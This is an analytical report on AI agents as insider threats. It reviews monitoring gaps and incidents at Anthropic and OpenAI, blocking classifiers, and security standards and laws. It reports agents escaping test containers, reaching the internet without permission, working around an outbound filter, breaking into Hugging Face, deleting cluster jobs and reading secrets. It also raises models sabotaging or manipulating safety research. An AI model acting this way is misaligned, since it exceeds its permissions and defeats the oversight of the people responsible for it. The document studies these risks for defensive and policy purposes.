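Claude models that monitor other Claude models may overlook their misconduct. Anthropic's researchers themselves spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and behavior tests. They found few important cases that the automatic checks had missed, and no sign that the checkers were deliberately lenient. This is somewhat reassuring, but a person reading the same transcripts might also miss subtle sabotage.

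The system also left out some of the places where it was most needed. As of April, it didn't cover most tests or reinforcement learning, which had a separate monitor. But Anthropic logged all training activity and most tests, which is why it could investigate the hacking exercises months later.

In one incident at Anthropic, monitoring couldn't catch an agent whose helpers deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive cluster. The employee who started the agent was using AI without logging, and the automatic monitoring didn't cover the agent or its helpers. Staff found out only because the jobs disappeared, and Anthropic has no record to confirm its view that the deletion was a mistake. It has since added blocking controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the agents from running without permission checks. But according to the August report, offline monitoring still doesn't cover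 every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

Monitoring can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for outside contractors who were rating its models. It also turned off logging of what the filters would have flagged, so there were no flags to reveal the problem. This case involved human contractors, but a company's monitoring of its AI agents could fail in the same way. OpenAI is adding programs that regularly test whether its controls still work.

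By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. These steps should close some of the gaps described in the August report, but some agents are still unmonitored, and Anthropic hasn't said how sensitive their work is.

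### Stopping an agent during the task

Anthropic's biggest change since July is a classifier (a model that sorts activity into categories) for use during tests. It checks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it stops that action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. This addresses the delay in the earlier incidents, because the agent stops even if nobody reads the alert for an hour.

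Letting the classifier end the task is practical because it looks for a narrow set of actions that a well-behaved agent should rarely take in a test. This would be much harder with an agent repairing a training cluster, because the agent may have to examine unfamiliar machines as part of its job. Anthropic hasn't published how often the classifier misses an escape or stops legitimate work.

Anthropic also uses a version of the classifier in training. It says it modified this version to avoid encouraging models to evade the monitor. The company has restarted most of its reinforcement learning, but some high-risk training tasks were still paused at the end of August, awaiting human review or an updated classifier.

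OpenAI already had a blocking system called auto-review, which it uses in its coding product, Codex, but did not use in the tests that led to the attack. When an agent tries to take an action that requires extra permission, another model reviews the action first and either blocks it or asks the user. After the attack, OpenAI ran this reviewer on some of the incident's records. In preliminary results, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

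This is promising because a company that ends a run at the first flag doesn't need the reviewer to catch every dangerous action. But OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested, how early the first flag came, or how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged. The test also used records of agents that nobody had blocked. A live agent might have responded to a refusal by trying something else, as these agents often did. And in normal use the reviewer checks only actions that require extra permission, while the agents built their first message board with the permissions they already had.

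OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, which used to focus on internal coding rather than research jobs. It aims to cover every job in which a model has tools. However, monitoring models' written reasoning has become less dependable, so companies also need to monitor what agents do.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how much the agents wrote about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack closely. An earlier page might not have stopped the attack. Staff had received alerts on June 27 and July 5, and both times the tests went on or soon resumed.

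Under a new rule, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, with someone on call at all hours for the most severe alerts. If the staff notified can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

Under this rule, people no longer need to prove that an agent is dangerous before they stop it. At Anthropic, by contrast, reviewers wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

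If OpenAI had followed its new timetable on July 19, it would have paused the agents by about 13:03, before they began reading its secrets at 14:43. But the timetable would have been too slow to stop the dataset that made Hugging Face's server disclose information in three minutes. Preventing that would have required a control that acted before the upload.

The rule also depends on how OpenAI ranks its alerts. A company that received 1,800 false alerts an hour couldn't pause work for each one, so it would have to pause only for the few that look most serious. In June, OpenAI's staff investigated a port sweep, found agents using an internal service to move through the network, and still decided the test could continue. The new rule would have helped only if OpenAI had ranked that alert among the most severe.

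## Do security standards and laws treat AI as an insider?

OpenAI set its new deadlines for pausing agents itself and can change them. A company can't drop an outside rule as easily, but most security standards and laws were written with people in mind. They usually treat an AI model as something an insider might steal, and only a few recent texts also treat it as an insider.

### Standards for protecting model weights

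The best-known scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND, an American research institute. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defines five security levels, each describing the defenses a company would need against a certain class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker the defenses should stop |
|---|---|
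| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

These attackers are all people or organizations. No level is about a model that tries to copy itself out.

Human insiders share a level with crime syndicates, which is an awkward fit because a syndicate needs money and skill to reach the weights, while an administrator may only need to log in. AI agents fit the scale even less well because they can combine an insider's access with skills that people usually associate with much stronger attackers. Anthropic says its ASL-3 security isn't meant to stop about ten state-backed groups that can build new attacks from previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's agents found at least three such flaws in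 one package service while holding a valid credential for it, although breaking into a package service is probably easier than stealing well-guarded weights.

RAND advised AI companies to authorize fewer people to access weights, set up insider-threat programs, and have outside teams simulate attacks. This is still good advice, but a company that follows it has to count its agents as well as its people. If 20 employees keep their access and each runs five agents under their own account, 120 insiders can reach the weights. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, also said that some developers still keep weights on researchers' laptops, though this is probably becoming rarer. A coding agent on such a laptop might reach the weights without access to the data center.

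RAND has since applied the same approach to research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal the ideas behind a model and proposes five levels of protection. These ideas are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and a thief may learn one from a short conversation. A research agent reads much of this material to do its job, so a company can block its access to the weights but not to the ideas it is helping to develop.

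A newer standard does cover the model itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what RAND's top security level would require of data centers that develop advanced AI. The project behind it has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A web version of the standard's *threat model* says that misaligned or compromised models might sabotage research or copy themselves out, and calls them "a distinct form of insider threat". It also aims to keep research accurate and available as well as secret, which matters because a model can corrupt an experiment without stealing anything.

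AI insiders appear only in a standard for the highest security level, but agents already work at companies well below it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article about securing internal models, puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic may be below even that, because SL3 should stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, and Anthropic says it can't yet stop sophisticated insiders.

### What AI developers promise

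Anthropic narrowed its promises about human insiders in 2025. In October 2024, it published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included an insider-threat program, exercises simulating an insider attack, and fake model weights left as bait. The bait might also work on AI, since an agent fixing a sales report has no reason to open a file of weights. At that time, the ASL-3 standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an engineer secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. In May 2025, the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026).

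Anthropic called this revision minor, but it matters for AI because the company now defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights. The exclusion could therefore cover agents that train models, as well as technicians at the cloud companies that host those systems.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is much more explicit about AI. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, describes what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the industry should do. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for concerning behavior by insiders ("humans as well as AI systems themselves").

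Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover the insiders that its own current security standard leaves out. At the same threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models won't significantly help even insiders with the most access, up to the chief executive, to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also argue that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own.

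Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay its own work if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that can automate AI research. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The argument about competition is reasonable, but it means Anthropic's protection against its own models depends partly on what other companies do.

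Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets January 1, 2027 as the target date for having central records of all the company's critical development work and using AI to search them for concerning behavior by insiders, "both human and AI". The company also thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If Anthropic only just meets its target and automation comes that early, the monitoring will be ready just as the company starts to need it, with hardly any time to find out whether it works.

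These dates are public goals, which Anthropic distinguishes from hard commitments. One goal was a prototype research environment under extreme security, including isolation from other networks. In May, Anthropic moved its date from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on broader security improvements. Anthropic said in October that it had broadly achieved the substance of this goal, though it hadn't concentrated on the matching physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

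A second project checks that the text a model produces comes from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that someone had swapped or altered the model, but not that the model was misaligned, because a misaligned model's harmful output would come from the weights the company meant to run.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also recognize the danger from their own models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes a line from each company's framework. OpenAI wants safeguards that are robust to malicious people inside or outside the company and to "model misalignment risks". Google DeepMind describes possible measures for important internal uses where there is a significant risk of "the model undermining human control". Neither quotation specifies how capable an insider the safeguards should withstand, whereas Anthropic's exclusion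 makes clear whom its security isn't built to stop.

OpenAI's principle was already in place when its agents broke out in July, so it didn't guarantee safeguards that met it.

### The word "person" in U.S. rules

Pistillo and colleagues found that most U.S. rules on insider threats refer to an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", which excludes AI by definition. Their examples include legislation from 2016, a Defense Department policy from 2014, and a 2021 rule for contractors. An agency could follow all three and still have no insider-threat plan for an AI agent that reads classified files.

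The rules arguably reach the agent indirectly. The official definition of an insider threat covers unwitting harm, so an analyst whose agent leaks a file could count as one. Agencies also have to monitor user activity on classified networks, where an agent leaves traces like any other user.

This works reasonably well when one employee closely directs one agent, but it focuses the investigation on the employee instead of the model. The program would retrain or discipline the analyst, although the same model might be leaking files while working for a hundred other analysts. It would also have no reason to test the model before giving it access, because organizations don't vet an employee's software as they would a member of staff. And some agents run without an employee's instructions, so there may be no obvious person to treat as the unwitting insider.

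New guidance narrows the gap a little. According to SecureWorld, CISA's September 2026 revision of its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* drew attention to AI manipulation and to machine identities, the accounts and keys that programs use. This should encourage insider-threat teams to look at accounts that belong to no employee, which could be especially useful where many programs share one credential, as OpenAI's research jobs did. But the guide is advisory and doesn't change the word "person" in the binding rules.

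In February 2026, NIST, which also published the zero trust guidance, released a concept paper on identifying and authorizing AI agents. Giving agents separate identities would make them easier to limit and trace, but it wouldn't stop them from doing harm with permissions they are supposed to have. The paper is an early step toward guidance, so no agency or company has to comply with it.

Changing "person" to "person or AI system" would be a short edit, but it would give agencies duties they don't know how to perform. Their written guidelines for deciding whether someone's debts or foreign contacts should disqualify them from holding a clearance don't apply to a model. The wording is still worth changing, because until then an insider-threat office can reasonably say that AI agents are outside its responsibility.

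### Reports on internal use

Laws aimed at AI developers require companies to assess what could go wrong when they use their own models, rather than defining who counts as an insider. These assessments matter most for models the public never sees. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it in April. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic is less confident than before about the risks of its unreleased Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer register increases in ability.

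California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover developers' internal use of AI in nearly identical wording. Both require developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Developers should also review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

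Both laws cover much of what an AI insider might do without calling the model an insider. Circumventing oversight is a good description of OpenAI's agents working around an outbound filter. But the laws address catastrophic risk, so an agent that leaks a customer list or quietly weakens a sales report would normally fall outside these provisions.

European rules come closer to describing AI as an insider threat. The EU's AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful general-purpose models, but it doesn't make clear whether this includes models used only internally. The Code of Practice, which explains how providers can comply, is more specific, and has the plainest statement in any of these laws and official codes that a model can be an insider threat. It asks companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, including those "in the form of (self-)exfiltration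 or sabotage carried out by models".

Companies that sign the Code must also tell the European AI Office how they use each model, including whether it helps to develop, oversee or test other models. This would help the Office spot a model that could influence its successors or approve the work of its own copies.

All three sets of rules leave developers a lot of freedom over what to report. Delaney and colleagues, most of them at the policy institute IAPS, propose a single format that would satisfy all three. Whenever a developer started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would argue in a new report that the model was safe to use. Separate parts would cover misbehavior by the AI and threats from human insiders, each in terms of means, motive and opportunity.

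| | The AI misbehaves | A human insider misuses or steals the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Tests of its skills, including whether it can reason covertly | How much more the model would help someone than public models do |
| Motive | Staged temptations, records of cheating and other misbehavior | Staff vetting, records of security violations |
| Opportunity | The model's tasks and permissions, and how well the company monitors it | How many people have each level of access, and what stops misuse |

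The "opportunity" row would supply what the companies' published figures on agents and code leave out, because it would list each model's permissions.

Delaney and colleagues suggest sending the part about human insiders to regulators in confidence, since a dishonest employee could use it as a guide. They think the part about AI is more suitable for a public summary. But an AI could also use published details as a guide, which is why Anthropic leaves some weaknesses of its monitoring out of its public reports.

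Separating AI from human insiders makes the reports easier to organize, but some cases don't fit either part well. If an outsider hijacks an agent, the agent isn't acting on its own initiative and the employee who started it isn't malicious. The proposal covers outsiders only when they work with an insider. It also leaves out unintended failures, such as code that is wrong because the task was too hard. A report might therefore omit an agent that deletes other people's jobs by mistake, even though the mistake would show what a misaligned agent could do with the same permissions.

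### Which rules bind, and what compliance would show

| Standard or rule | Does it treat a model as a possible insider? | Who has to follow it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's five levels | No | Nobody | Assessors a company chooses |
| SL5 standard | Yes | Nobody | Assessors a company chooses |
| Anthropic's policy and roadmap | Yes | Anthropic, which can amend them | Its own leaders, with some outside review |
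| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks | As a risk alongside malicious people | The companies, by their own choice | Mainly the companies |
| U.S. insider-threat rules | Mostly not | Agencies and their contractors | The government |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | As a risk of internal use | Developers of the most advanced models | State authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Companies that sign it | European AI Office |

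Anthropic's outside review is limited. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. A full outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the company has removed information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also request a review. Otherwise, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the company's assessment is good enough, although at least 200 employees see the full report and can object.

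Two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, require a developer to follow the plan it publishes under them, but don't set a minimum standard for the plan. This gives developers a reason to keep the plan vague. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents, so breaking a promise in the policy doesn't necessarily break the law.

If a developer planned to have a monitor read 0.2% of some of its internal traffic, as Anthropic did, it could comply by monitoring only that much. rud.is reports that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in traffic monitored at that rate. Quarterly reports are also too slow to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but they might prompt a regulator to ask about the 0.2% rate before an incident happens.

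Meeting a security level would show even less about how well a company is protected against its own AI. A company that reached SL3 would have good defenses against criminal gangs, and some of them, such as dividing up its network, would also restrict its AI agents. But an assessor could award the level without examining what the agents do with their access. Complying with the EU Code's provision on insiders would be better evidence, because it requires measures against sabotage by models. Somebody would still have to attack those measures to find out whether they worked.

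In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule, under which developers would have to present safety cases covering alignment training, containment and monitoring before frontier training runs continue. The timing would be useful because a periodic report can describe a risk the company has been running for months, whereas a developer presenting a safety case would have to persuade someone before the run went ahead. The rule would also treat training itself as dangerous, which fits the events of May, when agents in OpenAI's training jobs were already getting onto the internet without permission.

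So far this is a company's opinion about what the law should require, and much would depend on who judged the safety case. The evidence could also be unreliable. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that developers would then have to consider whether the models had manipulated the results. An assessor who read a safety case based on such research would be relying partly on evidence produced by the AI insider under assessment.

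Assessors would also need to test the systems, because an accurate safety case can still omit the danger. Before July, OpenAI could truthfully have written that its test containers had no direct connection to the internet. An assessor who accepted that statement would have approved the test, but might have found the package service by spending a day looking for indirect connections.
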